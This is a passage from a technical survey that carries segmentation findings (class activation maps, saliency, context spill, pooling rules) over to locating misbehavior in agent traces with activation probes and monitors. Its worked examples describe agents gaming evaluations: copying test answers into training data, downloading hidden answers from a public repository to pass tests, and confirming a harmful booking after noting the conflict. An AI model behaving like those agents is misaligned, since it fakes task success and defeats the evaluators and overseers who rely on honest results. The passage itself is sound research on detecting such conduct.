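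Sun and colleagues found that the map is positive over 84 percent of the object area, which makes a strict bottleneck even less likely. If the last layer removed most of the information about the weaker parts, the map should be close to zero there or vary at random. The two findings are compatible if the last layer gives the body a small positive weight, in which case "weakened" is a better description than "lost".

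### Class activation maps against gradients

Another way to find out what affects a class score is to compute a *saliency map*, which shows the size of the score's gradient, |∂S/∂x|, at each input pixel. Maruf, Daw and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Discriminative Regions*, compared saliency maps with class activation maps on VOC. They split each object into a strong part, where the class activation map reaches at least 25 percent of its peak, and a weak part, where it doesn't. They then chose the best threshold for each method.

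| Map | Mean IoU | Precision | Recall, strong part | Recall, weak part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | 43.7 | 56.1 | 93.8 | 43.7 |
| Saliency | 37.7 | 45.9 | 75.4 | 55.6 |
| Saliency, smoothed | 44.0 | 52.2 | 84.3 | 60.0 |
| Saliency with superpixels | 49.0 | 60.0 | 80.9 | 61.8 |

Saliency finds more of the weak part, but it is noisier and has a lower overall score without further processing. The version with superpixels does best, although superpixels add outline information that the plain class activation map doesn't get. The class activation map itself defines the two parts, so the recall columns favor it on the strong part and saliency on the weak part. Maruf and colleagues consider the measures fair for judging how well another method fills the gaps that class activation maps leave.

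Saliency has wider coverage partly because, in a convolutional network, changing a pixel alters the features of nearby cells, so the pixel can have a gradient even if the map is zero at its location. Maruf and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. When the network's filters covered only one pixel, the two kinds of map performed about equally well, and saliency recovered more of the weak parts as the filters grew. Background pixels near the object get a gradient in the same way, which probably explains some of the lost precision. Saliency is therefore useful for checking that the body affects the score, but it doesn't show accurately where the body ends.

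### Context that looks like part of the object

Over-localization has a cause that a better loss or threshold cannot remove. In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) imagine an ideal map that gives each patch the exact probability that the image contains a duck, given that patch. They prove that a single threshold can separate the duck from the background only if every kind of duck patch predicts "duck" at least as well as every kind of background patch.

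Feet and water can break this condition. Suppose half of all patches come from duck images. Feet make up 2 percent of the patches in duck images and water makes up 40 percent. In the other images, which include geese and gulls, similar feet make up 1 percent and water makes up 10 percent. Then

p(duck | feet) = 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67

p(duck | water) = 40/(40 + 10) = 0.80

Any threshold that keeps the feet also keeps the water. More pictures of water without ducks would help. If water made up 40 percent of the images without ducks too, p(duck | water) would fall to 0.50, and a threshold of 0.6 would keep the feet and leave out the water. More images with the same proportions would not help, because the map already has the exact probabilities.

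The proof applies to maps that score each patch by how well it predicts the label. A method that also uses other information, such as object outlines, can still succeed. Image labels alone are not enough to distinguish an object from a background that appears with it every time and nowhere else. Step 8 of the ten-step trace, where the scoring program prints 99 percent, may be equivalent to such a background. If every contaminated run ended with such a score and no clean run did, the labels would give a detector no basis for excluding step 8.

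*Railroad is not a Train* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) measured this kind of spill on a version of VOC that also has masks for the background. For each pair of object and background, the measure is the number of background pixels that a method marked as the object, divided by the number of object pixels it marked correctly.

| Object and background | Plain CAM | SEAM | EPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat, water | 0.74 | 1.13 | 0.10 |
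| Train, railroad | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Train, platform | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

SEAM trains the classifier to produce consistent maps when the image changes size or position, which makes the maps cover more of the object. Plain CAM wrongly marked 74 water pixels as boat for every 100 boat pixels it marked correctly, and SEAM wrongly marked 113. EPS is the method from *Railroad is not a Train*.

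Rails, the standard example of spill, account for only a small share of the errors on trains. Plain CAM had an IoU of 52.9 percent on trains with railroads, or 0.89 missed or wrongly marked pixels for every correct one. Rails accounted for 0.11 of that 0.89, about an eighth. Water is a bigger problem for boats. SEAM's IoU on boats was 30.7 percent, or 2.26 wrong pixels for every correct one, and half of those wrong pixels were water.

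Widening a map can make spill worse, as SEAM's results suggest, but it does not always do so. *Saliency Guided Inter- and Intra-Class Relation Constraints for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2022) is too pessimistic in calling it inevitable that the background around an object lights up as the marked region grows. In Lee, Choi and colleagues' comparison, one method raised recall from 66.4 to 77.2 percent while lowering precision from 66.0 to 61.0. But removing the sigmoid raised recall to 78.9 percent and precision to 67.3, and it improved the maps for both boats and trains.

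### What extra information separates the two

EPS gets its extra information from a salient-object detector, a model that outlines whatever stands out in an image without naming it. Despite the similar name, the detector is unrelated to the gradient maps above. It outlines a train but usually not the rails, because they don't stand out. On images of trains with railroads, EPS raised the IoU from 52.9 to 78.1 percent. Rails explain only a small part of that gain, so the detector must also have helped with missing parts and borders.

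The detector had learned from masks that people drew for another dataset. With an alternative that needed no such masks, the final segmentation network's score on VOC's validation images fell only from 71.0 to 68.8. But both detectors rely on the object standing out. In one picture of a train, for example, the detector missed some small people next to it.

Lee, Oh and colleagues instead added the missing counterexamples, such as rails with the label "no train". To find them, they ran a classifier on images from outside VOC and kept those where it predicted a VOC class with a probability of at least 0.5. A person then removed the images that did contain the object. Adding one such image per class, 20 in total, raised the maps' average score from 49.8 to 51.8, although the gain varied a lot between random selections. With 5,190 images, precision rose from 61.9 to 66.5 percent and recall barely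 changed, as one would expect if the new images mainly reduced spill.

Adding the images with their "no train" labels raised the score only from 49.5 to 50.0. An extra training term that pushed the features of ordinary images away from those of the counterexamples raised it to 53.3. The labels alone may have helped so little because each cell of the network receives information from a wide area around it, so a classifier could learn to ignore empty rails and still respond to rails under a train. Choe and colleagues' proof does not account for this because it treats all patches of the same kind alike.

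A method that used only VOC's own images, pasting objects cut from them onto other backgrounds, gained 1.3 points over the same baseline, compared with 3.8 for the counterexamples. The classes that gained most from the counterexamples were trains, airplanes, boats, birds and horses, which tend to appear against the same few backgrounds. Results for dining tables got markedly worse. Lee, Oh and colleagues suspect the benchmark is at fault, since many of its "dining table" masks wrongly include the plates and food. A classifier that learned to exclude plates from tables would match those masks less closely.

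### Why borders are blurred

A class activation map has far fewer cells than the image has pixels. Even the relatively fine maps in *Railroad is not a Train* have one cell for each 8×8 block of pixels. Enlarging the map to full size fills the gaps with intermediate values, which blurs sharp outlines.

The same error at the edges lowers IoU most for small objects. If a mask extends half a cell, or four pixels, too far on every side, a square object 200 pixels wide gets a mask 208 pixels wide, and the IoU is still 0.92. A square object 20 pixels wide gets a mask 28 pixels wide, and the IoU falls to 0.51.

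Coarse cells cause only some of plain CAM's border errors. A mask that stops at a dog's neck has a false border there, however fine the grid. When Lee, Lee and colleagues compared the masks' borders with hand-drawn ones, plain CAM found 22.3 percent of the true borders, and 35.8 percent of the borders it drew were correct. EPS reached 60.0 and 73.1 percent, even though its grid also had one cell for every eight pixels.

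### What persists with newer models

In 2025, Cai and Abhayaratne still found all of these problems in maps from ordinary classifiers. The maps missed parts of large objects, marked background around small ones, and had borders that did not follow the objects' outlines. Region-CAM reduced the errors, but its maps scored only 58.4 on VOC's validation images and 36.4 on COCO's.

The 2026 systems that take outlines from large pretrained models are less likely to produce head-only masks, because their outlines don't depend on how strongly a classifier responds to each part of an object. They can still get an object's extent wrong if the outlining model divides the image badly, as EntitySeg often did, and they can still give a good outline the wrong name, as happened with SAM3's cushion.

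These systems should also have less trouble with rails and water, since they learned outlines from masks rather than from image labels. But if the part of the system that chooses names learned "boat" from pictures of boats on water, it could still label an accurately outlined patch of sea "boat".

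## Deciding what the map should mark in a text or an agent trace

All the segmentation scores so far compare a map with an outline that a person drew around an object. Misbehavior often has no such outline, so someone has to choose what a map of a trace should mark, and in what units, before anyone can call it too small or too wide. Depending on that choice, the same map can be perfect or worthless.

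### Five possible targets

The map could mark the user's *request* for something harmful, the agent's *stated intent* (where it writes what it is about to do), the *act* itself, the *earliest cause* (the first step that sent the run off course), or the *visible consequence*.

In the ten-step trace, the agent copies test answers into its training data and then scores 99 percent. Suppose that at the end of step 3, after seeing a score of 81 percent, it also writes that the test answers would help. Here is the IoU of two maps, one marking steps 4 to 7 and one marking only step 8.

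| Target | Correct steps | Map of steps 4–7 | Map of step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | none | 0 | 0 |
| Stated intent | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Act | 4–7 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Earliest cause | 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Visible consequence | 8 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Cause and all it affects | 4–10 | 0.57 | 0.14 |

Nobody asked this agent to cheat, so the correct map of harmful requests is empty. The last row follows Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, who define failure-related steps as the decisive error plus every later step it affects.

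The earliest cause is the hardest of these to define. In the table, only actions count as causes. If a plan counts too, the earliest cause moves to step 3 and the first map's IoU falls from 0.25 to 0.

This ambiguity is common in real runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had the language model Claude read 95 failed runs and record where each first went wrong. For 88 of them, Zhang, Yin and colleagues had already published an expert's choice of decisive error. Claude and the expert chose the same step in 40 runs. Claude chose an earlier step in 37, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the agents only acted on it at the expert's step. Claude chose a later step in 11, mostly because the agents had repaired the error the expert marked and then failed because of another.

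Wang and colleagues did not measure how well Claude's annotations agree with a person's, so the exact counts are uncertain. But the gap between the first error and the final symptom was large, with a median of 67 percent of the run. In the median run, the first error came 18 percent of the way through.

Other teams have settled this question with different rules. The instructions in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) are to mark a single critical step, and to prefer the earlier one if a later step only repeats or spreads the mistake. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels every step that contributed to the failure. That seems safer when a run has more than one fault, as 34 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs did. *HINTBench* (2026) instructs a judge to evaluate the agent's actions and reasoning but not what its tools returned, which would rule out marking the 99 percent in step 8.

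*TrajAudit* (2026) describes a way to check whether a marked step caused a failure. Annotators replaced the step with a corrected one and let the agent continue from there. If the run then succeeds, the original step probably contributed to the failure, although another correction might have worked too.

For reward hacking, the annotators in *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) recorded several positions instead of one: where the agent explored, prepared, first tried the hack and first succeeded, and where the result appeared. The median first attempt came 60 percent of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76 percent. Ordinary errors started much earlier in Wang and colleagues' runs. The two sets of runs differ in many ways, but a detector that learned from failed tasks to favor early steps would probably search too early in the run for hacks.

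What the map should mark depends on how it will be used. It should mark the request or the stated intent if the goal is to stop a run in time, and the earliest cause if a developer wants to repair the agent. A reviewer often needs only the consequence.

### Tokens, sentences, chunks or steps

The size of the unit also changes the score. Suppose step 5 is 500 tokens long and the command that copies the answers takes up 25 of them. A map that marks the whole step has an IoU of 1 if the unit is the step, but only 25/500 = 0.05 if the unit is the token.

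Tokens allow the most precise map, but it is often unclear which ones to label. "Riga is in Estonia" is false, but it can be corrected by changing either "Estonia" to "Latvia" or "Riga" to "Tallinn". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that words before the claim is complete have no truth value, so in "The city of Riga is in Latvia" only "Latvia" has one. Common probes still confidently classified words such as "the" and "of" as true or false. In ordinary text, a developer doesn't know in advance which token will complete a claim.

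Sentences suit factual claims but not commands or code. Chunks can keep a command together with the reasoning that led to it, and Alfano and colleagues chose them partly so that an alert during the reasoning would count as correct. Steps are easy to count, but one step may contain pages of text. In general, a larger unit makes small errors in location matter less but gives the reviewer more to read.

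### How traces differ from images

Steps 2 and 7 of the example could be the same training command, and step 7 belongs to the hack only because step 5 changed the data. Image patches can be ambiguous too, like the furry torso that might belong to a dog or a cow, but in a trace an earlier step can make an ordinary later step wrong. In 74 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents kept and reused something that an earlier error had corrupted. This dependence on earlier steps also causes downstream contamination, where the steps after an error look worse than the error itself.

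A detector that reads activations can in principle tell steps 2 and 7 apart, because a token's activation also reflects the text before it. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that commas and periods carry a summary of the sentiment in the preceding phrases. For some sentiment tasks, these summaries affected the model's output at least as much as the phrases themselves. A high score on a period may therefore reflect words well before it. Image networks also mix information across cells, but they do so from all sides, while a left-to-right language model can carry information only forward.

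Harm can also come from a combination of harmless steps. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to the image method of the same name, gives the example of an agent asked to book a spa session for a client. One screen shows that the session uses a hot tub at 40 °C, and another shows that the client is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The request and each screen are harmless on their own. Human annotators who saw single pages flagged 2 of 144 from harmful tasks and 3 of 144 from safe versions of the same tasks.

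Standard multiple instance learning assumes that a positive bag holds at least one positive item, so it doesn't fit this case. *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with pictures of beaches. Sand also appears in deserts and water at sea, so only the two together indicate a beach.

For the spa booking, a map could mark the two conflicting facts or the click that confirms the booking. The click is probably the better target for a probe, since the model has read both facts by then and its activations may reflect the conflict. Agents that reason in writing sometimes state the conflict, which is a clearer place to mark. In 81 to 87 percent of one DeepSeek model's harmful runs, the agent wrote down the conflict and then confirmed anyway.

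*SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with agents that do scientific research. Each tool call can pass a safety check on its own even though the sequence points toward something dangerous. A checker given the full call history caught 78.8 percent of the dangerous sequences that a monitor of single calls had missed. Context helps with detection, but it doesn't determine which call the map should mark.

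Negative examples are also less reliable in traces than in images. People who label images rarely overlook a dog in plain view, but a "clean" trace may only be one in which nobody noticed the misconduct. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. It found the hidden answers in a public repository, downloaded them and converted them to the required format. The result passed all ten tests and earned full reward, as did an honest run on the same task, so labeling traces by whether they passed would mark both runs as clean.

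Such gaps can teach a detector the wrong target. Suppose 100 runs copy the test answers. In 60 of them the score jumps to 99 percent, which makes a reviewer suspicious enough to label the run "misbehaved". The other 40 score modestly, and the reviewer labels them clean. No honest run reaches 99 percent. The "misbehaved" label then applies to 60 percent of the runs that copy and to every run that scores 99 percent. An ideal map of what predicts the label would therefore mark the score more strongly than the copying.

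Finer labels can miss misconduct too. Alfano and colleagues inspected chunks of harmful traces that were labeled "harmless" but flagged by their probe, and many looked harmful.

### Evidence outside the trace

Some traces don't show whether misbehavior occurred at all. Zheng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 a sample of 40 trajectories, some with reward hacking and some without, along with the task description and the final result. Over three trials, its yes-or-no verdicts were right 36.4 percent of the time. By majority vote across the trials, it missed 65 percent of the hacks and flagged 62.5 percent of the runs without hacking.

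Besides the trace, the annotators who settled the labels used the grader's source code to determine which attempts could affect the score, and the outcome records to determine whether an attempt had done so. Some agents tried to exploit a weakness that the grader didn't have, and the annotators could judge those cases only because the grader's output and the reward records were still available.

The model's accuracy was 36 percent, whereas a coin flip would be right about half the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the trajectory alone contains too little evidence, which is plausible but cannot fully explain accuracy below chance. The result suggests that the model defined reward hacking differently from the annotators, or that the sample contained unusually misleading cases. The same model was the best monitor on HackBench, where it had to find the hacked commands in a trace.

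Zheng and colleagues' own system, which used records from the evaluation infrastructure, decided 87.5 percent of 144 runs and was right on 96 percent of those it decided. The 36 percent figure came from different runs, and about a quarter of the 144 just executed a known correct solution, so the gap between 36 and 96 percent probably overstates the value of the extra records.

The cause of a failure can also lie outside anything the agents did. Wang and colleagues found that 25 of the 58 longer, hand-built runs in Zhang, Yin and colleagues' dataset ended after the model provider's content filter rejected a request and the coordinating agent crashed. The surrounding program then printed a final answer of its own. In 21 of those runs, the dataset lists an agent other than the coordinating one as the cause. An earlier mistake may well have contributed, but no agent wrote the answer that was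 marked wrong.

### What segmentation predicts

Despite these differences, some of the arithmetic behind the segmentation errors doesn't depend on pixels, which is a reason to expect similar errors in text and traces. The five predictions below are inferences from that arithmetic and the image results, not findings from published work on misbehavior detectors. Because an image has no order in time, segmentation can't help predict whether a map will peak on a precursor of the misbehavior or on a consequence of it.

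1. The map will miss weakly indicative parts of the misbehavior. In the ten-step trace, a detector trained on coarse labels should respond more to copying the test answers in step 5 than to the ordinary training command in step 7. Once step 5 has raised the trace's score, training gives little further push to find step 7. To test this, we need a separate measure of how indicative a step is, such as how rarely similar steps occur in clean traces. If the map itself defined the weak parts, the prediction would be true by definition. It would be false if the map found the common-looking bad steps as often as the distinctive ones.

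2. The map will mark context that accompanies the misbehavior. A score of 99 percent is to label leakage roughly what water is to boats. This prediction fails if harmless steps that often accompany misbehavior get marked no more often than other harmless steps in the same traces.

3. The pooling rule, which turns the unit scores into one score for the whole, will govern the size of the map. With the maximum, one hacked command with a score of 5 gives the whole trace a score of 5. With the mean, a single command among 264 would need a score of 1,320 to do the same, so training will tend to raise the scores of other steps too. The image evidence for this is thin, since switching from the maximum to the average only slightly improved the placing of boxes. To refute it, train two detectors that differ only in pooling and set their thresholds to give the same rate of false alarms on clean traces.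 If they mark about the same number of steps in the bad traces, pooling doesn't govern the size.

4. Good detection will not ensure good localization. Finding one bad step is enough to classify a bad trace, while one false mark is enough to misclassify a clean one. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that a detector that wrongly marks 1 percent of the items in every negative bag gets 99 percent of those items right and every one of those bags wrong. They also conclude from earlier comparisons that the best method for classifying bags is rarely the best for classifying items. If the detectors that did best on whole traces also did best on steps, across several datasets, this prediction would be wrong.

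5. Coarse labels will suffice where the target fills most of each positive example, and fail where it is sparse. If nine in ten tokens of a medical article are medical, giving every token the article's label is right 90 percent of the time. In a trace with one hacked command out of 264, the same shortcut is wrong for 263 of them. Raw scores would make this prediction look true too easily, because marking everything already gives an IoU of 0.9 in the first case. A fairer test compares each detector with one trained on fine labels for the same data. The prediction is wrong if the gap between the two doesn't widen as the target becomes sparser.

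## Training a detector on coarse labels and reading a map from it

An image classifier averages each pattern over all cells, so the same weights can also score each cell separately. These cell scores form the class activation map. Text detectors can combine their unit scores in ways other than averaging, and the method determines which units' scores increase during training.

Most of the detectors in this section are probes. For each token t, a linear probe computes a *logit* z_t, a weighted sum of the model's activations. The function σ turns it into a probability, so a logit of 0 means 0.5 and a logit of 4 means 0.98. The label covers only the whole text, so a pooling rule has to combine the logits into one score S. If the text contains misbehavior, the loss is −ln σ(S), and training raises each logit in proportion to

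(1 − σ(S)) × ∂S/∂z_t

This quantity is the token's *push*. For a clean text, the factor in front becomes −σ(S), which turns the push downward.

The example below is a text labeled "misbehaved". It has five tokens, whose logits are currently 4, 2, 2, −1 and −1. Suppose the three tokens with positive logits belong to the misbehavior and the other two don't.

### Copying, averaging and picking the highest

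The simplest method copies the text's label to all n tokens and trains on each one separately, without pooling. The loss is −(1/n) Σ ln σ(z_t), and each token's push is (1 − σ(z_t))/n.

Mean pooling sets S = (1/n) Σ z_t, so every token gets a push of (1 − σ(S))/n. Maximum pooling sets S to the highest logit, which gets the whole push of 1 − σ(S). Top-k pooling sets S to the average of the k highest logits, and each of those gets a push of (1 − σ(S))/k.

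| Rule | Token at 4 | Each token at 2 | Each token at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied label | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.146 |
| Mean | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Maximum | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 3 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0 |

For the mean, S is 6/5 = 1.2 and σ(1.2) is 0.77, so each token gets (1 − 0.77)/5 = 0.046. The scores of the two harmless tokens rise as fast as those of the other three, and only clean texts with similar tokens can lower them.

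Copying the label is worse for this text, because it pushes scores up hardest on the tokens that look most harmless. Taking the maximum doesn't raise the score of any harmless token here, but it also leaves out two tokens that belong to the misbehavior. Top-3 pooling raises exactly the right tokens, but only because k matches the number of bad tokens. In a HackBench trace with a single hacked command, it would also raise the scores of two clean commands.

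*Noisy-or* pooling treats the units as independent and computes the probability that at least one is bad, 1 − Π(1 − σ(z_t)). *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) lists it among the possible replacements for the mean and the maximum. Because small probabilities add up over many units, a detector can classify a bad trace correctly without giving any command a high score. If each of 264 commands has a 2 percent chance of being a hack, noisy-or gives the trace a 99.5 percent chance of containing one. Wang, Li and Metze (2018) report in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* that noisy-or failed at localization in their earlier work on sound recordings.

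### Why copied labels mark context

With copied labels, the best possible score for a type of token is the share of its appearances that come from bad documents. If the training data have equal numbers of tokens from bad and clean documents, this is

p = f₊/(f₊ + f₋)

where f₊ and f₋ are the type's shares of the tokens in bad and clean documents.

| Type of token | Share of bad documents | Share of clean documents | Score |
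|---|---|---|---|
| Offending | 5% | 0.1% | 0.98 |
| Context | 15% | 3% | 0.83 |
| Neutral | 80% | 96.9% | 0.45 |

The calculation is the same as for the duck's feet and the water. A threshold of 0.5 marks both the offending tokens and their context, so recall is 1 but precision is 5/20 = 0.25.

A threshold of 0.9 would remove the context and keep the offending tokens, which still rank highest. But some misbehavior looks ordinary. The training command in step 7 of the label-leakage trace might be as common in clean traces as in bad ones, which would give it a score of 0.5. No threshold could then keep step 7 and remove the context.

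*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes safeguards for Anthropic's Claude models, makes a similar argument about the start of a conversation. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless text, and only one later turns harmful. Copying each conversation's label to all of its text marks the shared beginning as harmful in one conversation and harmless in the other, so training pushes the detector's score for that beginning toward 0.5.

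### Weighting tokens by their own scores

The solution in *Constitutional Classifiers++* keeps the copied labels but gives each token's loss a weight that depends on its logit:

L = Σ w_t ℓ_t, with w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ)

Here ℓ_t is the ordinary loss for token t, and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens s. The temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are. A very high temperature weights all tokens equally, and a temperature near zero puts nearly all the weight on the token with the highest logit.

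In the five-token example, a temperature of 1 gives weights of about 0.78, 0.105, 0.105, 0.005 and 0.005. If we treat the weights as constants, the push on each token is w_t(1 − σ(z_t)), which is 0.014 for the top token, 0.013 for each token with z_t = 2 and 0.004 for each token with z_t = −1. The push is less concentrated than the weights because the top token's loss is already close to zero.

The weighting matters more in clean texts. If the same five logits came from a clean text, copied labels would push the top token down by 0.20, and the weighted loss would push it down by 0.76. The weighted loss therefore applies most of its correction to confident false alarms, while letting a harmless opening in a bad text keep a low score with almost no penalty.

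If every document has exactly the mix in the table, τ is 1 and the weights are held constant when computing the gradient, training with this weighting settles at scores of 0.93 for offending tokens, 0.56 for context and 0.17 for neutral text. This supports the argument about harmless openings, since neutral text falls well below 0.5. But the weighting lowers all three logits by 1.36, so their order stays the same, and context still scores above 0.5. Real documents vary in their mix, which could help the detector separate context from misbehavior.

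The result also depends on whether the gradient passes through the weights. If it does, the detector can reduce its loss by moving weight to tokens that already score high. The pushes in the example become 0.042, 0.005 and −0.003, so the top token's score rises most and the harmless tokens' scores fall.

A related rule applies the weights to the logits instead of the losses, so S = Σ w_t z_t. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, call this a softmax probe. The push is (1 − σ(S)) w_t (1 + (z_t − S)/τ), which can be negative even for a token with a positive logit. At a temperature of 1, it is 0.033 for the top token and −0.002 for each token with a logit of 2, because raising one of those logits would take weight away from the top token and lower S. McKenzie and colleagues used a temperature of 5, which makes the weights much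 more even (0.33, 0.22, 0.22, 0.12 and 0.12).

### Choosing the temperature

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, tested these rules by training models to locate the first mistake in a mathematical solution, where the only label was whether the final answer was correct. Each item in the bag is a *prefix*, meaning the solution up to some step, and a prefix is bad if it contains a mistake.

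With maximum pooling, the model soon gave meaningful scores only to the last prefix. That prefix contains the whole solution, so its score is enough to predict the label. An image classifier has no equivalent reason to produce this form of displacement. A probe on a language model could have the same problem, because activations late in a text can reflect everything before them.

Their alternative takes a weighted average of the probabilities p_t, with weights proportional to exp(p_t/α). They treat the weights as constants when computing the gradient to keep training stable. They also prove that if the temperature α is small enough, only the correct labeling of the items minimizes the expected loss. The proof assumes a limit on how much more often harmless items appear in bad bags than in clean ones. Step 8 of the label-leakage trace would break this assumption if a score of 99 percent never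 appeared in a clean run.

The proof gives little information about how strongly training favors the correct labeling. If a bag has two bad items and the model gives one a probability of 1 and the other 0, then at α = 1 the pooled probability is 0.73, and the missed item raises the loss to 0.31. At α = 0.1, the pooled probability is 0.99995 and the loss is almost zero, so the missed item still raises the loss slightly in theory but has very little effect on training.

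High temperatures cause the opposite error. Suppose the model correctly scores one bad step as 1 and nine clean steps as 0. At α = 1, the pooled probability is only 0.23, so training raises the clean steps' scores too. At α = 0.2, the pooled probability is 0.94. But with 263 clean commands instead of nine, it falls to 0.36, so a long trace with one hack needs an even lower temperature. Mathematical solutions tolerate higher temperatures because every prefix after the first mistake counts as bad.

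On ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first mistake, the method averaged 40.2 out of 100 with a 7-billion-parameter model. The best competing method scored 38.1, and a method that sums step scores, giving every step equal credit, scored 32.5. In a separate comparison with cleaner labels, the weighted average at α = 0.2 beat the other pooling rules and came close to a model trained on step labels. Jia and colleagues chose the temperature for their main results using the step labels in one of ProcessBench's four parts, much as segmentation researchers tune on pixel masks.

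### Learned attention

An attention probe learns its weights separately from its scores. It computes two numbers for each token, an attention score u_t and a value v_t, and combines them as

S = Σ a_t v_t, with a_t = exp(u_t) / Σ exp(u_s)

In a bad text, training pushes each value v_t by (1 − σ(S))a_t and its attention score by (1 − σ(S))a_t(v_t − S). If the five values are 4, 2, 2, −1 and −1 and the weights start out equal, each value is pushed by 0.046, the same as under mean pooling. The attention scores are pushed by 0.130, 0.037, 0.037, −0.102 and −0.102, so attention begins to move toward the high values.

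Wang, Li and Metze point out that the opposite happens in clean texts, where training moves attention toward low values. Suppose a clean text has two tokens with values of 3 and −3 and attention weights of 0.05 and 0.95. The pooled score is −2.7, which correctly classifies the text as clean. A map of values would still give the first token a probability of 0.95, and training hardly corrects this because the token's attention weight is small. In one of their recordings, which contained no bus, attention was mostly on moments with a low "bus" probability, so training left false "bus" detections elsewhere uncorrected.

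### Averaging over windows

A single token can score high for a trivial reason, such as an alarming technical term in a harmless question. A *rolling window* reduces this problem by averaging the last M logits:

z̄_t = (1/M)(z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1})

The detector can then use the highest window average as the text's score, and each token in that window gets (1 − σ(S))/M. With windows of two tokens, the example's window averages are 3, 2, 0.5 and −1, so the first two tokens get 0.024 each and the rest get 0. *Constitutional Classifiers++* combines windows of 16 tokens with the weighted loss, and the combination let through fewer attacks than either technique alone.

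He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that probes trained with weighted losses still rely too much on a few keywords. They instead average the scores of the eight highest-scoring windows, so that an alarm needs support from several windows. They also penalize uneven scores, but only in harmless conversations, because the evidence in a harmful one may be scattered.

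The top eight windows may share most of their evidence, though. Windows of 16 tokens that start one token apart overlap almost completely, so eight in a row cover only 23 tokens. One token with a logit of 32, surrounded by zeros, raises the mean of all 16 windows that contain it to 2. The average of the top eight then equals the maximum. To discount such a spike, the rule would need to average more than 16 windows or use windows that don't overlap.

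He, Sel and colleagues did find better detection. On conversations about chemical weapons, their pooling rule alone raised the score for one model from 78.9 to 81.0, on a measure that emphasizes low false-alarm rates. Scores varied by 1 to 3 points between training runs, so that gain is uncertain, but scores for two other models also improved. The new probe still raised false alarms in long technical conversations with many sensitive terms.

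Averaging over 16-token windows also affects where the map peaks. A single offending token raises the average at its own position and the next 15, so a map of the averages extends past the offending text. A map of the original logits avoids this delay, but training constrained only their averages. Sixteen logits of 1 give the same window score as one logit of 16 and fifteen zeros, just as very different image maps can give the same class score.

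### How pooling changed the size of sound maps

Wang, Li and Metze directly tested how pooling affects localization, although they used sound data. They trained the same network with five pooling rules on ten-second recordings, using labels such as "bicycle" for the whole recording. They then compared its predictions with labels for each second.

One of the rules, *linear softmax*, weights each probability by itself: S = Σ p_t² / Σ p_t. In a bad example, it raises the probabilities that are above S/2 and lowers those that are below it. For the five tokens, whose probabilities are 0.98, 0.88, 0.88, 0.27 and 0.27, S is 0.81. The push on the logit is 0.008 for the top token, 0.038 for each middle token and −0.020 for each harmless token.

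| Pooling rule | Precision | Recall | F1 for seconds | F1 for whole recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 49.0 | 27.7 | 35.4 | 45.3 |
| Mean | 36.0 | 48.5 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Linear softmax | 45.6 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 49.5 |
| Exponential softmax | 38.2 | 48.6 | 42.8 | 48.5 |
| Attention | 36.8 | 44.2 | 40.1 | 49.2 |

The network with mean pooling marked 2.4 times as many seconds as the one with maximum pooling. This is stronger evidence than the small difference in image boxes that pooling controls the size of a map. The test is imperfect because Wang, Li and Metze tuned the thresholds for classifying whole recordings and did not match the false-alarm rates.

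The mean was best for whole recordings but only third for individual seconds, so good detection did not ensure good localization. With about two million training recordings, however, the mean had the highest F1 for individual seconds, at 46.8, compared with 45.4 for linear softmax. But it made so many false detections that linear softmax had a much lower overall error rate.

### Short training texts and very long prompts

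A pooling rule that works on short texts can fail on long ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and also set the alarm thresholds on short prompts. They tested the probes on prompts filled with code from public repositories. The benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers built the attack prompts in a similar way, hiding requests before, after or between the repositories.

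| Probe | Long attacks missed | Benign long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Mean in training, highest moving average in use | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Rolling-window attention | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Maximum with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |

The mean failed because the harmless code diluted the attack. If an attack has 200 tokens with logits of 10 and the other 899,800 tokens have logits of −1, the attack raises the mean by only 0.002.

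Attention can concentrate on the attack, but it must concentrate more as the prompt gets longer. For 200 attack tokens to receive half of all attention, each needs 4 times the weight of a harmless token in a 1,000-token prompt and about 4,500 times the weight in a 900,000-token prompt. If a probe is trained only on short prompts, nothing in its training requires it to learn such a large difference.

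In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the attention probe flagged none of the benign long prompts and missed most of the attacks. They write that attention probes overtrigger on long prompts, but that would mean too many false alarms, the opposite of what they found.

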